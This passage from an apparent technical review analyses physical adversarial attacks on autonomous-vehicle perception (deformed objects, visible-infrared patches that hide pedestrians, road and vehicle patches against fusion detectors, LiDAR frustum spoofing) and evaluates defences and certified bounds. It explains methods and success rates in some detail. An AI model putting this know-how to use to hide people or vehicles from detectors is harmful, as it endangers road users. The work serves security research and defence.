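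The success of simple augmentation would support the idea that stronger training objects help if the objects used for it were fully optimised, but the paper's appendix does not give the number of steps they received. It states only that both defences generated their objects by the same method. If the augmentation objects also received only two steps, something else must explain the lower success rate.

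The experiment is good evidence against training with a two-step attack, but weak evidence against adversarial training in general. It also does not show that training with longer attacks would work. MSF-ADV can deform the entire surface of its target, which may leave no ordinary part for the detector to recognise. But people can still recognise a cone after a change of 2 centimetres, so a network could in principle learn to do so too.

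The procedure stopped after two steps to limit computation. Each step that alters pixels takes one forward and one backward pass through the detector. A step that alters an object also requires placing the object in the scene, tracing the LiDAR's beams, rendering the image and computing the cell features, then carrying the gradients back through all of these operations. MSF-ADV does this for two detectors at once.

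Cao and colleagues give no timings, but the number of attack steps allows a rough estimate of the computation. Counting only passes through the detector, and not rendering, two attack steps per update take about three times the computation of ordinary training, and 1,000 steps would take about 1,000 times. Keeping the same object from one update to the next, as Tu, Li and colleagues did, avoids most of this extra computation. Since only the camera detector was being retrained, leaving the LiDAR out of the training attack would also have freed computation for more steps.

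### Hiding people from visible and infrared cameras

Surveillance systems and some vehicles pair an ordinary camera, which records reflected light, with a thermal infrared camera, which records heat radiation. A printed colour pattern hardly shows up in the infrared, so fooling both cameras with one object should be as hard as fooling a camera and a LiDAR. As with that pair, an attacker can get around this by changing the object's shape.

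Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, attached patches of white insulating material to a person's clothes. A patch looks white to the visible-light camera and cold to the infrared camera, with the same outline in both images. They used a program to search for an outline that makes both detectors miss the person. The search needs only the detectors' confidence scores, so the attack is black-box.

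Lowering the sum of the two detectors' scores worked poorly because the search concentrated on whichever detector was easier to fool. Wei, Huang and colleagues instead used an attacker's counterpart to MaxSSN, judging each outline by the detector on which it had made less progress. This raised the success rate from 50.8% to 73.3%.

The simulation used 120 images in which the detectors reliably found the pedestrians. With the best outline and position, the patches hid people from both detectors in 67.5% to 83.3% of images, depending on the detector design. Circles, squares, rectangles and triangles of the same size did so in about 5% on average, so covering part of the body was not enough.

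They then cut out the patches and filmed a person wearing them, with about 200 frames for each condition.

| Condition | Frames in which both detectors missed the person |
|---|---|
| Indoors, standing, facing the cameras at 4 metres | 73.5% |
| Turned by 15 degrees | 67.0% |
| Turned by 30 degrees | 46.5% |
| At 6 metres | 71.0% |
| Sitting | 61.5% |
| Outdoors | 57.0% |

The patch lost over a third of its effect when the person turned by 30 degrees, because its outline looked narrower. Optimising the outline for several angles at once raised the success rate by about 30 percentage points on average. In a separate test on a vehicle, the success rate fell from 96.5% at 1 metre to 83.5% at 5 metres.

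Wei, Huang and colleagues describe their attack as the first to deceive two kinds of sensor in the real world. Cao and colleagues had already recorded a printed cone with a camera and a LiDAR, although only in miniature. The infrared study used full-size patches and both sensors, which makes it the more complete physical test. But a separate detector processed each camera's images, so the results, as with Apollo, apply to systems that combine finished detections and may not carry over to a trained fusion layer.

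The study also includes two defences, both tested only in simulation and against the version of the patch that succeeded 73.3% of the time. Smoothing the images lowered the success rate only to 64.2%, probably because the patch has a uniform surface and smoothing leaves its outline largely intact. Adversarial training lowered the rate to 50.0%.

That is a larger improvement than two-step training gave Cao and colleagues, but half of the attacks still succeed. The paper does not describe the training examples or report clean accuracy after training. It cites the work that introduced FGSM, so the detectors may have been trained on small pixel changes instead of patches. If so, they were trained against a different attack, and the result is weak evidence of what training on patches could achieve.

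### Newer patches and what they assume

Recent visible-infrared attacks exploit other physical links between the two images. *CDUPatch* (2025) uses colour. Dark surfaces absorb more sunlight and become warmer than pale ones, so a printed pattern can also appear in the infrared image. The method needs strong contrasts, often black and white, which people notice easily, and it depends on sunlight and wind.

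Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MEC-Patch*, instead combine materials with different emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 that describes how well a surface radiates heat. A surface with emissivity $\eta$ and absolute temperature $T$ radiates

$$j=\eta\sigma T^4$$

where σ is a physical constant. Take a metal with an emissivity of 0.15 and a ceramic with 0.90. At 20°C they radiate about 63 and 377 watts per square metre, and at −20°C about 35 and 210. The ceramic radiates six times as much in both cases, so the pattern should survive changes in the weather.

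The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, from Huang and colleagues' comparison. The first column covers five detectors and three recorded datasets. The second covers the same detectors in simulated snow, desert and city scenes.

| Patch | Recorded datasets | Simulated environments |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.9–16.5 | 0.4–1.4 |
| Wei, Huang and colleagues | 30.6–52.0 | 15.2–21.4 |
| *CDUPatch* | 57.5–73.2 | – |
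| *MEC-Patch* | 64.1–86.1 | 53.5–59.0 |

Against YOLOv3 on the same dataset, the older patch scores 52.0% here, compared with 83.3% in its own paper. The two figures probably measure different tasks, because the original work searched for the best outline for each pedestrian, while this comparison concerns patches meant to work on many targets.

*MEC-Patch* exists only in simulation, and its physical model is generous to the attacker. A surface that radiates poorly also reflects the heat radiation of its surroundings, which an infrared camera records as well. Including this reflection, the total is

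$$\eta\sigma T_{\text{object}}^4+(1-\eta)\sigma T_{\text{surroundings}}^4$$

Suppose the patch is at 20°C and its surroundings are at 10°C. Including reflected radiation, the ceramic then sends out about 413 watts per square metre and the metal about 373, a ratio of 1.1 instead of 6. If the patch and its surroundings are at the same temperature, the contrast disappears. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the reflection but argue that the object's own radiation dominates in typical driving conditions. In this example, the metal reflects about five times as much radiation as it emits. An infrared camera could still record the remaining difference, and a cold, clear sky would increase it, but the pattern would depend on the surroundings after all. The paper reports no test of a defence.

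Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, attack the fusion step more directly. Their patch imitates rust, mud or stains so that people are less likely to notice it. They also shift the target in the infrared image, so the two cameras place it at different positions. A fusion layer that expects matching positions then combines the target's features in one image with background features in the other. In the linear model, the shift adds disagreement (the term with $d$) to an alteration that both sensors share.

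The targets include C2Former and COMO, which merge visible and infrared features inside the network, so this work covers a case that the earlier tests with separate detectors did not. However, a patch cannot produce the shift. Zhu and colleagues cut the target out of the infrared image, fill the hole by software and paste the target back elsewhere. They justify this as a model of moving scenes, in which cameras with different exposure times or frame rates record an object at slightly different positions. Such mismatches occur, but in the attack the direction and size of each shift are chosen to do the most damage. The method therefore combines a digital attack with a simulated physical one.

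Timing errors can be just as harmful to camera-LiDAR detectors. *Safety in Embodied AI* describes DejaVu, a digital attack in which delaying the LiDAR data by one frame reduced 3D detection mAP by 88.5%. An attacker who could both disrupt synchronisation and place an object on the road would have more options than MSF-ADV or a timing attack provides alone.

### Defences that do not need an unaltered sensor

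Repairing each sensor's data before fusion is an alternative to finding an intact sensor. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model*, do this with an image generator that has learned to turn noise into realistic pictures. Their method, DIFFender, works as follows:

1. Add a moderate amount of random noise to the image.
2. Let the generator remove the noise twice, once with a text prompt such as "adversarial" and once with an empty prompt.
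3. Compare the two results, which differ most where there is a patch, and average the difference over three repetitions.
4. Mark that area and let the generator redraw it to fit the rest of the image.

Simply adding noise and then removing it did not work, because enough noise to destroy the patch also destroyed the scene. Wei, Kang and colleagues adapted the method to infrared images, which have less texture, and report good protection in digital and physical tests. They argue that adversarial training often fails against kinds of patch it was not trained on, a problem that a general image generator might avoid.

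DIFFender handles visible or infrared images one at a time. Cleaning both images before fusion would be a natural defence against a joint patch, and it would not depend on a disagreement between the sensors, but the paper's experiments do not include a fused detector. The generator can remove a patch from a person's clothes and leave the person in the image, but if it treats the deformed cone of Cao and colleagues as an anomaly and redraws the area as empty road, the detector will miss the cone, as the attacker intended.

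Among later work on camera-LiDAR detectors, *Safety in Embodied AI* lists a 2024 attack with an adversarial object on nuScenes and a 2026 defence by El-Fatyany that screens the inputs of fusion detectors. A screening method that looks for contradictions between sensors would face the same difficulty as the odd-one-out network, because an object hidden from both sensors produces no contradiction.

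Cao and colleagues suggest adding a radar, or more cameras and LiDARs at different positions on the car. A shape that works from one viewpoint might fail from another, and the attacker would have to fool all the sensors at once. They did not test this, and they warn that changing an object's shape can also change its radar reflections. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR perception, describes an object intended to fool all three types of sensor, with smooth metal to deflect radar, a coloured patch for the camera and reflective properties that interfere with the LiDAR.

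## Physical attacks through one sensor on recent fusion models

An attacker who deforms an object must fool both the camera and the LiDAR. A printed patch or a laser alters the data of only one sensor, so fusion should help defend against it. Fusion did little to protect AVOD, which stopped detecting most vehicles when its images were altered, but AVOD is an early design with a single camera. Later fusion networks are far more accurate on clean data and might also be harder to attack.

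Cheng and colleagues tested six recent fusion models with patches that alter only the camera image. The models were TransFusion, DeepInteraction, UVTR, PointAugmenting and two detectors named BEVFusion, one by Liu, Tang and colleagues at MIT and the other from Peking University (PKU). They used the best-performing public version of each model. None had adversarial training or a fusion layer meant to exclude an altered sensor. The title of the BEVFusion-PKU paper describes the model as "robust", but this refers to robustness to LiDAR failures, not to attacks.

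These fusion models owe most of their accuracy to LiDAR, so the camera seems an unpromising target. DeepInteraction has a published nuScenes mAP of 0.692 with LiDAR alone and 0.699 with both sensors. Cheng and colleagues chose to attack the camera because printing a patch is cheap, while attacks on LiDAR need laser equipment or an industrial 3D printer. They assume the attacker has white-box access and can record camera and LiDAR data beforehand, at the place chosen for the attack or while following the target vehicle.

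### Finding the sensitive parts of an image

To decide where a patch should go, the attacker could optimise a separate patch for every part of the image, but this would take far too long. Cheng and colleagues instead optimise one pattern $p$ for the whole image, together with a mask $M$ that controls where the pattern replaces the original image $x$:

$$x' = x \odot (1-M) + p \odot M$$

Where the mask is 0 the image stays as it was, and where it is 1 only the pattern remains. The program looks for the pattern and mask that minimise

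$$\mathrm{MSE}\big(f(x', l),\, 0\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}(M, 0)$$

Here $f$ gives the confidence scores of the detected objects, $l$ is the unaltered point cloud, and MSE is the mean squared difference from zero. The first term rewards low scores, and the second penalises a large mask. If covering a stretch of road lowers the first term by 0.02 and raises the second by 0.01, that stretch stays in the mask. If covering it lowers the first term by only 0.001, the mask there fades towards zero. After 2,000 rounds, the mask shows where changing the image lowers the scores most.

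Cheng and colleagues average the results over ten scenes. They call a model object-sensitive if its average mask value is more than three times as high on objects as on the background, and globally sensitive otherwise. Both BEVFusion models were globally sensitive, and the other four models were object-sensitive.

### A patch on the road and a patch on a car

The two kinds of sensitivity require different attacks. For the first, Cheng and colleagues took a nuScenes recording of a car waiting at a traffic light and placed a 2 by 2.5 metre patch on the road, 7 metres ahead. They optimised the patch on the first 245 frames to hide every object in view, then tested it on the remaining 245, in which other road users had moved or arrived.

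For the second attack, they put a patch one metre square on the back of a vehicle driving ahead, covering about a ninth of its rear. They again used half of a recording to make the patch and the other half to test it. In both attacks, the program projects the patch into the image from its 3D position and varies its brightness, contrast and saturation, so that the pattern might still work once printed.

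The table gives results without and with the patch. BEVFormer, which uses only cameras, is there for comparison.

| Model | Sensitive area | mAP, patch on road | Score of target, patch on vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | Whole scene | 0.824 / 0.353 | 0.712 / 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | Whole scene | 0.886 / 0.553 | 0.714 / 0.219 |
| TransFusion | Objects | 0.758 / 0.759 | 0.655 / 0.070 |
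| DeepInteraction | Objects | 0.807 / 0.808 | 0.658 / 0.110 |
| UVTR | Objects | 0.850 / 0.862 | 0.894 / 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | Objects | 0.724 / 0.716 | 0.734 / 0.177 |
| BEVFormer | Objects | 0.519 / 0.514 | 0.955 / 0.095 |

The patch on the vehicle worked against all six fusion models. On average, the vehicle's detection score fell from 0.728 to 0.156, about half the 0.3 that Cheng and colleagues require for a valid detection. They report average scores, so it is unclear in what share of frames each model missed the vehicle. Detection of other objects hardly changed.

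The intact LiDAR data did little to protect the target's score, which fell by 79% on average in the fusion models and by 90% in the camera-only model. TransFusion ended with the lowest score of all, even though it starts from LiDAR detections. In DeepInteraction, adding the camera raised mAP by 0.007, but a patch that affects only the camera removed 83% of the target's score. If patches were the only threat, a LiDAR-only version of the same detector would be the better choice.

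The patch on the road affected only the two BEVFusion models. The paper's abstract reports a fall from 0.824 to 0.353 for this attack, but that is the result for BEVFusion-PKU, and BEVFusion-MIT lost less. For pedestrians, BEVFusion-PKU's AP fell from 0.990 to 0.242. An attacker needs no access to the target to use such a patch, and it can hide people who were not nearby when the attacker made it. But both halves of the recording show the same junction from the same spot, so the test does not show whether one patch would work at another junction.

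The road patch also works only at close range. In a further test on BEVFusion-PKU, a 3-by-5-metre patch removed 59% to 71% of the mAP at distances from 7 to 9 metres, 9% at 9.5 metres and almost nothing at 10. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the patch covers too few pixels at longer distances. This can only be part of the reason, because the image area of a flat patch on the road shrinks roughly with the cube of the distance, which makes it only about 15% smaller at 9.5 metres than at 9.

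Some single-class results change just as abruptly. AP for cars and other large vehicles fell by 84% with the patch at 8 metres and by 3% at 8.5 metres. Each figure comes from one scene and apparently from one optimised patch, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single value.

A patch on a vehicle keeps its effect for longer. In the CARLA driving simulator, a patch one metre square kept DeepInteraction's score for the target at 0.146 from 15 metres away. A patch half as wide and half as high worked at 8 metres, but at 10 metres the score was 0.402 and the model detected the vehicle again.

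### Simulated and printed patches

Cheng and colleagues also used CARLA to test the road patch at a simulated junction. BEVFusion-PKU's AP for pedestrians fell from 0.457 to 0.184, although the patch was made using data with different pedestrians. When they repeated the test with lighting from four times of day, AP fell by 53% to 66%.

For the physical test, the researchers printed a road patch and asked three volunteers to stand where pedestrians stand in a nuScenes recording. They photographed the scene with a phone on a tripod, at the height of the dataset's front camera. They replaced the front-camera images in 30 frames of the recording with these photographs and left the other cameras' images and the LiDAR data unchanged. BEVFusion-PKU's average score for the volunteers fell from 0.672 without the patch to 0.217 with it. In a morning session, it fell from 0.663 to 0.253.

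The camera recorded a real patch, but no LiDAR recorded the same scene. This matters less than it would for a deformed object, because a flat print hardly changes the distances LiDAR measures. The detector also gave the volunteers without the patch almost the same score as the original pedestrians (0.673), which suggests that swapping the images did not disturb it. A more serious limit is that the test covered only one globally sensitive model at one location. Cheng and colleagues also did not print a patch for a vehicle, although the vehicle attack was the one that succeeded against all six models.

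### What the image network changes, and what it does not

Cheng and colleagues trace the difference between the two groups to the image backbone rather than the fusion layer. Both globally sensitive models use SwinTransformer, a transformer in which distant parts of an image can exchange information directly. The object-sensitive models use convolutional networks, mostly versions of ResNet. These networks combine features from small neighbourhoods, usually 3 by 3 cells, so a pattern on the road has less influence on the detection of a pedestrian further away.

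To test this, they retrained BEVFusion-MIT with ResNet50 as its image backbone and kept the fusion method the same. The sensitive areas then lay more on the objects, which is good evidence that the backbone matters. However, they show only the new sensitivity map and do not repeat the road-patch attack, so it is unknown how much protection the change gives.

They recommend ResNet50 as the safer choice. It might stop a patch on the road from hiding distant objects, but patches on vehicles worked just as well against the models that already used it. It also does not seem to help against attacks that create false objects, judging by the one in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (Wang, He and colleagues, AAAI 2026).

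Their attack, AdvRoad, uses a poster of 2 by 4 metres that looks like road surface and makes a detector report a vehicle where it lies. It works in two stages:

1. Train a network to turn random numbers into posters. A second network, which has learned from over 2,000 drone photographs of roads, penalises posters that do not look like road. The victim detector supplies the other part of the loss, which falls as the detector becomes more confident that there is a vehicle at the poster.
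2. For a given scene, adjust the random numbers to make the false vehicle more convincing. They must stay close to their starting values so that the poster still looks like road.

The attacks targeted three camera-only bird's-eye-view detectors, each with both kinds of backbone. The posters were 7 to 10 metres away, and the table gives the percentage of 2,000 attempts in which the detector reported an object within 2 metres of the poster's centre.

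| Detector | ResNet50 | SwinTransformer |
|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 62.6 | 60.2 |
| BEVDet4D | 49.1 | 39.1 |
| BEVFormer | 44.5 | 37.3 |

All three detectors were slightly to moderately easier to fool with ResNet50. This fits Cheng and colleagues' explanation, because the false vehicle appears at the poster and the pattern does not have to influence anything far away. The rates include every box with a confidence above 0.1, so they would be lower at Cheng and colleagues' threshold of 0.3.

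Wang, He and colleagues also printed a poster on banner fabric and tested it with a detector trained for their own camera. The poster produced a false vehicle in 49% of frames in sunlight, 28% in shade, 40% when wrinkled and 20% indoors.

None of their targets was a fusion model. A LiDAR would record empty road at the poster's location, which would be evidence against the false vehicle, but it is an open question whether a fusion model would reject it. Cheng and colleagues tried only to hide objects, and in their tests the detectors missed a vehicle that the LiDAR had recorded clearly.

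### Defences against the patches

In the first version of their paper, Cheng and colleagues describe five ways of processing the image before detection: JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction, median smoothing, an autoencoder and added Gaussian noise. Cao and colleagues had tried the first four on deformed objects. Cheng and colleagues applied each method at several strengths to DeepInteraction, with the patch on the vehicle. Stronger processing lowered the attack's success rate, but the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time at any strength that left ordinary detection largely intact.

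These methods mainly remove faint changes to pixels, whereas a patch can use any colours. Cheng and colleagues report no attempt to adapt the patch to the processing, so an adaptive attacker would probably do better still. The only other defence they tried was changing the backbone, and they did not retrain any model on patches.

Training recent fusion models on adversarial patches would be worth testing, because training on rendered rooftop objects reduced the attack success rate against the fusion detector MMF from about 50% to 15%. The program that projects patches into the image could supply the training examples. Making one patch takes about 3.1 hours on a single graphics processor, so the training would have to reuse a patch from one update to the next, as Tu, Li and colleagues did with their object.

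Wang, He and colleagues retrained their camera-only detectors for two more epochs with posters added to the training data. An earlier attack by some of the same researchers uses one fixed poster for every scene, and its success rate fell from as high as 91% to below 2%. AdvRoad, which can produce any number of different posters, still succeeded about 20% of the time. A network can easily learn to recognise one known pattern, so a fair test of such a defence needs an adaptive attack.

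### False LiDAR points that agree with the camera

Attackers can also use a laser to add false points to the lidar data. Hallyburton and colleagues found that spoofing that ignores the camera rarely fools a fused detector, because the false points do not match the image. They designed the frustum attack to make the points consistent with the image.

A frustum is the wedge of space, near and far, that appears within one box in an image. The attacker picks a real vehicle in the camera's view and fires laser pulses so that the LiDAR records a cluster of false points inside the vehicle's frustum, but closer or further than the vehicle. Both sensors then record a car in the same direction, and the false distance cannot be detected from the image. The attack is black-box, and the attacker only needs to know where the real vehicle is.

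A short calculation shows how much room this leaves. Suppose a fusion rule accepts a LiDAR box if its projection into the image has an IoU of at least τ with the camera's box. Take a real car at distance $D$ straight ahead and a false car of the same size at distance $d$, and suppose the camera is level with the cars' roofs. Ignoring the cars' length, the smaller box then lies entirely inside the larger one, and

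$$\mathrm{IoU} = \left(\frac{\min(d, D)}{\max(d, D)}\right)^2$$

The rule accepts every distance between $D\sqrt{\tau}$ and $D/\sqrt{\tau}$. If the real car is 20 metres away and τ = 0.5, a false car passes at any distance from 14.1 to 28.3 metres. Raising τ narrows the range but also rejects real cars whose boxes are slightly off.

Feature-level fusion has a similar weakness. Unless BEVFusion estimates a car's distance very precisely, it will place some of the real car's image features in the map squares that contain the false points, and those features will support the false points.

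Agreement between sensors is useful evidence only if false data would usually fail to agree. Suppose one cluster of points in 1,000 is false, and a consistency check accepts 99% of real clusters. If the attacker ignores the camera and the check accepts 1% of false clusters, only about one in 100,000 accepted clusters is false. If the attacker follows the line of sight and the check accepts 99% of false clusters, one in 1,000 accepted clusters is false, the same proportion as before the check.

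*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles*, a web page by the same Duke University research group, lists six kinds of detector that the attack compromised, three that use only LiDAR and three fusion designs. One fusion design uses the first sensor's detections to guide the search in the second sensor's data, another combines finished detections, and the third merges features. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues' project page, *frustum attack*, also shows false detections in Baidu Apollo. Cheng and colleagues attribute the attack's success against Apollo to the greater weight Apollo gives to LiDAR results, so a rule that favoured the camera might have done better against this attack and worse against patches.

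The attack also got past CARLO, SVF and ShadowCatcher, three defences designed to protect LiDAR perception from spoofing. CARLO and ShadowCatcher check whether an object blocks laser beams as a solid body would. SVF changes the detector so that it also processes a front view of the point cloud. The defences listed do not include adversarial training of a fused detector, or fusion layers such as LEL and the odd-one-out network.

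An odd-one-out network would have difficulty here in any case, because the camera and LiDAR features both indicate a car. It would need an input that measures distance independently, such as radar or the stereo depth map in the detector of Yang, Lin and colleagues. Comparing each frame with earlier ones may not be enough either, because Hallyburton and colleagues misled the tracking software that links detections over time by keeping the false points consistent over many frames. A false car that starts at the real car's position and drifts away slowly would stay close to the position predicted from earlier frames.

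Some fusion models turn image pixels into extra "virtual" points and add them to the LiDAR point cloud. Cheng and colleagues argue that altering the image then also alters the point cloud, so a patch could add false points without a laser. They did not test a model of this type.

### Newer LiDAR networks

The damage from false points also depends on the network that processes the point cloud. Chandorkar and colleagues compared two established LiDAR-only detectors, PointPillars and CenterPoint, with two newer ones, PillarNeSt and FocalFormer3D. PointPillars and PillarNeSt group the points into vertical columns called pillars, while CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D use small blocks called voxels. The models had only ordinary training, and the attacks were digital.

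The table shows the percentage of AP that each detector lost on nuScenes under three of the five attacks. The first figure is for cars and the second for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

| Detector | Points added | Points removed | Points moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars (older, pillars) | 85.4 / 36.5 | 25.9 / 17.7 | 10.0 / 23.9 |
| PillarNeSt (newer, pillars) | 32.2 / 54.8 | 24.6 / 41.1 | 20.2 / 38.9 |
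| CenterPoint (older, voxels) | 3.9 / 21.9 | 15.1 / 31.7 | 65.5 / 85.8 |
| FocalFormer3D (newer, voxels) | 7.8 / 31.8 | 20.6 / 34.8 | 38.9 / 81.5 |

Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that recent models are as vulnerable as their predecessors. The table supports this for pedestrians and riders, where PillarNeSt lost more than PointPillars under all three attacks. The evidence is less clear for cars, because each newer detector's worst loss was well below that of the older detector with the same kind of grid. On the Waymo dataset, though, moving points made CenterPoint lose 91.0% of its AP for cars and FocalFormer3D lose 88.5%.

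These are shares of each model's own clean score, which is higher for the newer models. On nuScenes, PillarNeSt has a clean mAP of 66.9 and PointPillars has 35.9, so PillarNeSt could lose a larger share and still find more objects.

The type of grid a detector uses seems to matter more than the model's age. Pillar-based detectors were weak against added points, and voxel-based detectors were weak against moved points. The first column, which covers added points, is the closest to a physical attack because a laser can add points but cannot shift each existing point by a chosen amount. Voxel-based detectors did much better in that column, although these attacks could place points more freely than a laser can.

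Chandorkar and colleagues suggest that FocalFormer3D's transformer lets disturbances far from an object affect its detection. Cheng and colleagues explained the effect of road patches on SwinTransformer the same way, and they tested that explanation by replacing the network. Chandorkar and colleagues report no such test.

The black-box attack in the comparison had little effect, with losses typically below 2.6%. It searches for small, concealed changes to the points, whereas the frustum attack, also black-box, adds a whole cluster where it is consistent with the camera image. We can therefore infer little from this result about how well these networks would withstand a laser attack.

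The comparison also does not show what happens after fusion. BEVFusion groups LiDAR points into voxels too, so it may share the weakness of voxel-based detectors to moved points. The camera might compensate for some of the loss, or it might support a false cluster and make detection worse. Chandorkar and colleagues recommend adding adversarial examples to the training data but do not report testing how much that would help.

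## What the tests cover and what a physical attacker can do

Adding adversarial examples to the training data, as Chandorkar and colleagues recommend, prepares a detector for the kinds of change those examples contain. An attacker with a printer, a workshop or a laser can make changes that those examples don't include. The more these two sets of changes overlap, the better a good test score predicts how the detector will handle attacks on the road.

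### Two sets of changes

Researchers train and score a defence on a set $S$ of allowed changes to the sensor data. Call the changes that a physical attacker can cause $P$. If every member of $P$ also belongs to $S$, then

$$\max_{\delta \in P} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

and a detector that withstands all of $S$ also withstands the physical attacker. If part of $P$ lies outside $S$, a low error on $S$ guarantees nothing about that part.

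For an image of 640 by 640 pixels, $S$ might contain every change of at most 8 units per value. A printed patch of 100 by 60 pixels covers only 1.5% of the image, but if it turns a dark car door white, it changes values by about 200, or 25 times the bound. A change of 8 units in every pixel is in $S$, but no patch of that size can produce it. So neither $S$ nor the set of changes a patch can make contains the other. The deformed cone of Cao and colleagues belongs to neither set, because moving its outline by one pixel replaces orange with road grey and also moves LiDAR points.

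Enlarging $S$ until it contains $P$ does not solve the problem, because a bound loose enough to cover the patch, such as 200 units per value, would also let the attacker erase most of the picture.

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tested defences for image classifiers against three well-known physical attacks. They found that adversarial training with PGD and randomized smoothing, which averages a network's answers over noisy copies of the input, both had limited effect. Training on images with small adversarial rectangles placed in them worked much better.

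*PBCAT* (2025) reports that training image detectors against small per-pixel changes also made them more robust to physically realizable attacks, although nobody had designed that training for this purpose. Adding adversarial patches to the training helped further, with a 29.7% improvement in detection accuracy against one adversarial clothing texture. Training on one set can evidently help on another, but the inequality means this can't be assumed.

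The evidence is less encouraging for bird's-eye-view detectors. In *SABER*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) designed an object that stands beside a vehicle, without touching it, and makes camera-only detectors misplace or miss the vehicle. They also trained one of these detectors, BEVDet, against PGD changes of up to 8 units. The table gives its mAP before and after this training.

| BEVDet | Clean images | Plain object added | Adversarial object added |
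|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.309 | 0.263 | 0.130 |
| PGD training | 0.284 | 0.237 | 0.147 |

The adversarial pattern removed 51% of the remaining score before adversarial training and 38% after it. The training added only two epochs, with adversarial examples making up a tenth of the data, so stronger training might work better. But Li, Xiang and colleagues reused the object they had designed for the ordinary detector, and one designed for the retrained detector would probably do more damage. Their test scenes held up to 15 of these objects, though, which is more than most attackers would place.

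### What a proved bound covers

The problem is clearest in certified defences, because they define $S$ exactly. Each comes with a proof that no change in $S$ can alter the output, however the attacker finds the change.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, obtain such a proof for models with several inputs by hiding most of the data. One of their tests is road segmentation, in which a network labels each pixel as road or not road from a colour image and a depth image, both of 375 by 1,242 pixels. The method has three steps:

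1. Pick 9,000 colour pixels and 1,000 depth pixels at random and blank out the rest.
2. Run the network on what remains.
3. Repeat this 100 times and give each pixel the label with the most votes.

An attacker who changes a few pixels affects only the votes in which one of those pixels happened to be picked. With $r_1$ altered colour pixels and $r_2$ altered depth pixels out of 465,750 each, the chance that a random selection misses all of them is about

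$$p = \Big(1-\frac{9000}{465750}\Big)^{r_1}\Big(1-\frac{1000}{465750}\Big)^{r_2}$$

The theorem guarantees a label if its share of the votes exceeds that of the other label by at least $2(1-p)$. A lead can't be larger than 1, so $p$ must be at least one half. The paper doesn't calculate the resulting limit for its settings, but if the attacker changes equally many pixels in both images, no guarantee can extend beyond 31 changed pixels in each, even when the vote is unanimous. Estimating the vote shares from only 100 runs lowers this limit further.

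Thirty-one pixels is a patch of roughly 5 by 6 pixels. If each pixel covers a width equal to one thousandth of the distance to the object, a patch one metre square must be about 180 metres away to look that small. Every patch attack described so far therefore falls outside the guarantee, as does a deformed cone at braking distance.

A small cluster of false LiDAR points comes closer to staying within the guarantee's limit. If the attacker leaves the colour image alone, that limit rises to 322 depth pixels, because the method keeps so few of them. Wang, Fu and colleagues recommend keeping fewer pixels from whichever sensor is more exposed. But the limit is on altered pixels, and software that fills gaps in a depth image can spread one false point over many of them.

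The proof also concerns pixel labels, not boxes around objects. A detector built the same way would have to find cars from 2% of the colour pixels and 0.2% of the depth pixels, and run many times per frame. In the other test, on recognising emotions from video with sound, the method guaranteed correct answers for over 40% of clips when an attacker could change 8 of the 108 image frames and 8 audio frames, but for none when the attacker could change 10 of each.

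### Certifying a turned or shifted car

*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certifies camera-LiDAR detectors directly, against a very different set of changes. Its $S$ contains every view of an ordinary car in front that has turned by up to 30 degrees either way, or is 10 to 15 metres ahead. Turning a car changes many pixels by large amounts, so a small per-pixel bound would exclude such turns even though cars make them at every junction.

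The method adds random noise to the image and the point cloud, runs the detector many times, and takes the median confidence. A median over noisy copies cannot change abruptly when the input changes a little. If the image moves by a distance $M_x$ and the point cloud by $M_p$ (square roots of summed squared changes), the combined change, measured in units of the added noise σ, is

$$d = \sqrt{(M_x/\sigma_x)^2 + (M_p/\sigma_p)^2}$$

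The median confidence after the change is then at least as high as the confidence at percentile $\Phi(-d)$ before it, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With noise of 0.25 in both inputs, $M_x = 0.15$ and $M_p = 0.2$, the combined change $d$ is 1 and the percentile is 16. So if 84% of the noisy runs gave a confidence above 0.8 before the change, the median after it is still above 0.8.

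A turn of 30 degrees is far too large for one such step. Huang, Li and colleagues therefore divide the range into 600 intervals of a tenth of a degree, run the detector 1,000 times for each, and combine the guarantees for the intervals into one for the whole range. Applying the same reasoning to each coordinate of the box gives a lower limit on its IoU. The result holds with 95% confidence and depends on an assumption about how the data change within an interval, which they checked by experiment but did not prove.

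The table gives the percentage of 62 simulated scenes with each guarantee. The first figure is for detection with a confidence above 0.8, and the second is for a box with an IoU above 0.5.

| Detector | Sensors | Turn up to 10° | Turn up to 30° | 10 to 15 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8 / 0 | 75.8 / 0 | 27.4 / 0 |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| CLOCs | Both | 88.7 / 100 | 50.0 / 53.2 | 61.3 / 48.4 |
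| FocalsConv | Both | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The paper's introduction cites 100% certified detection and 53.23% certified IoU under rotation, but the first figure is for FocalsConv and the second is for CLOCs, and no detector achieved both. Only CLOCs, which combines finished detections from two networks, had guarantees for both detection and IoU over the full ranges. The zeros for FocalsConv's boxes at 30 degrees reflect real failures rather than a weak proof, because a direct search for the worst angle also found a bad box in every scene.

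Unlike most robustness tests, this one changes both sensors' data together, as a real object would. But it uses an ordinary car and doesn't cover unusual shapes, printed patterns or lasers, and the method would be hard to extend to them. Testing one rotation angle already takes 600,000 detector runs per scene. Adding a second quantity, divided as finely, would raise that to 360 million, and the rooftop mesh of Tu and colleagues has 486 coordinates to vary.

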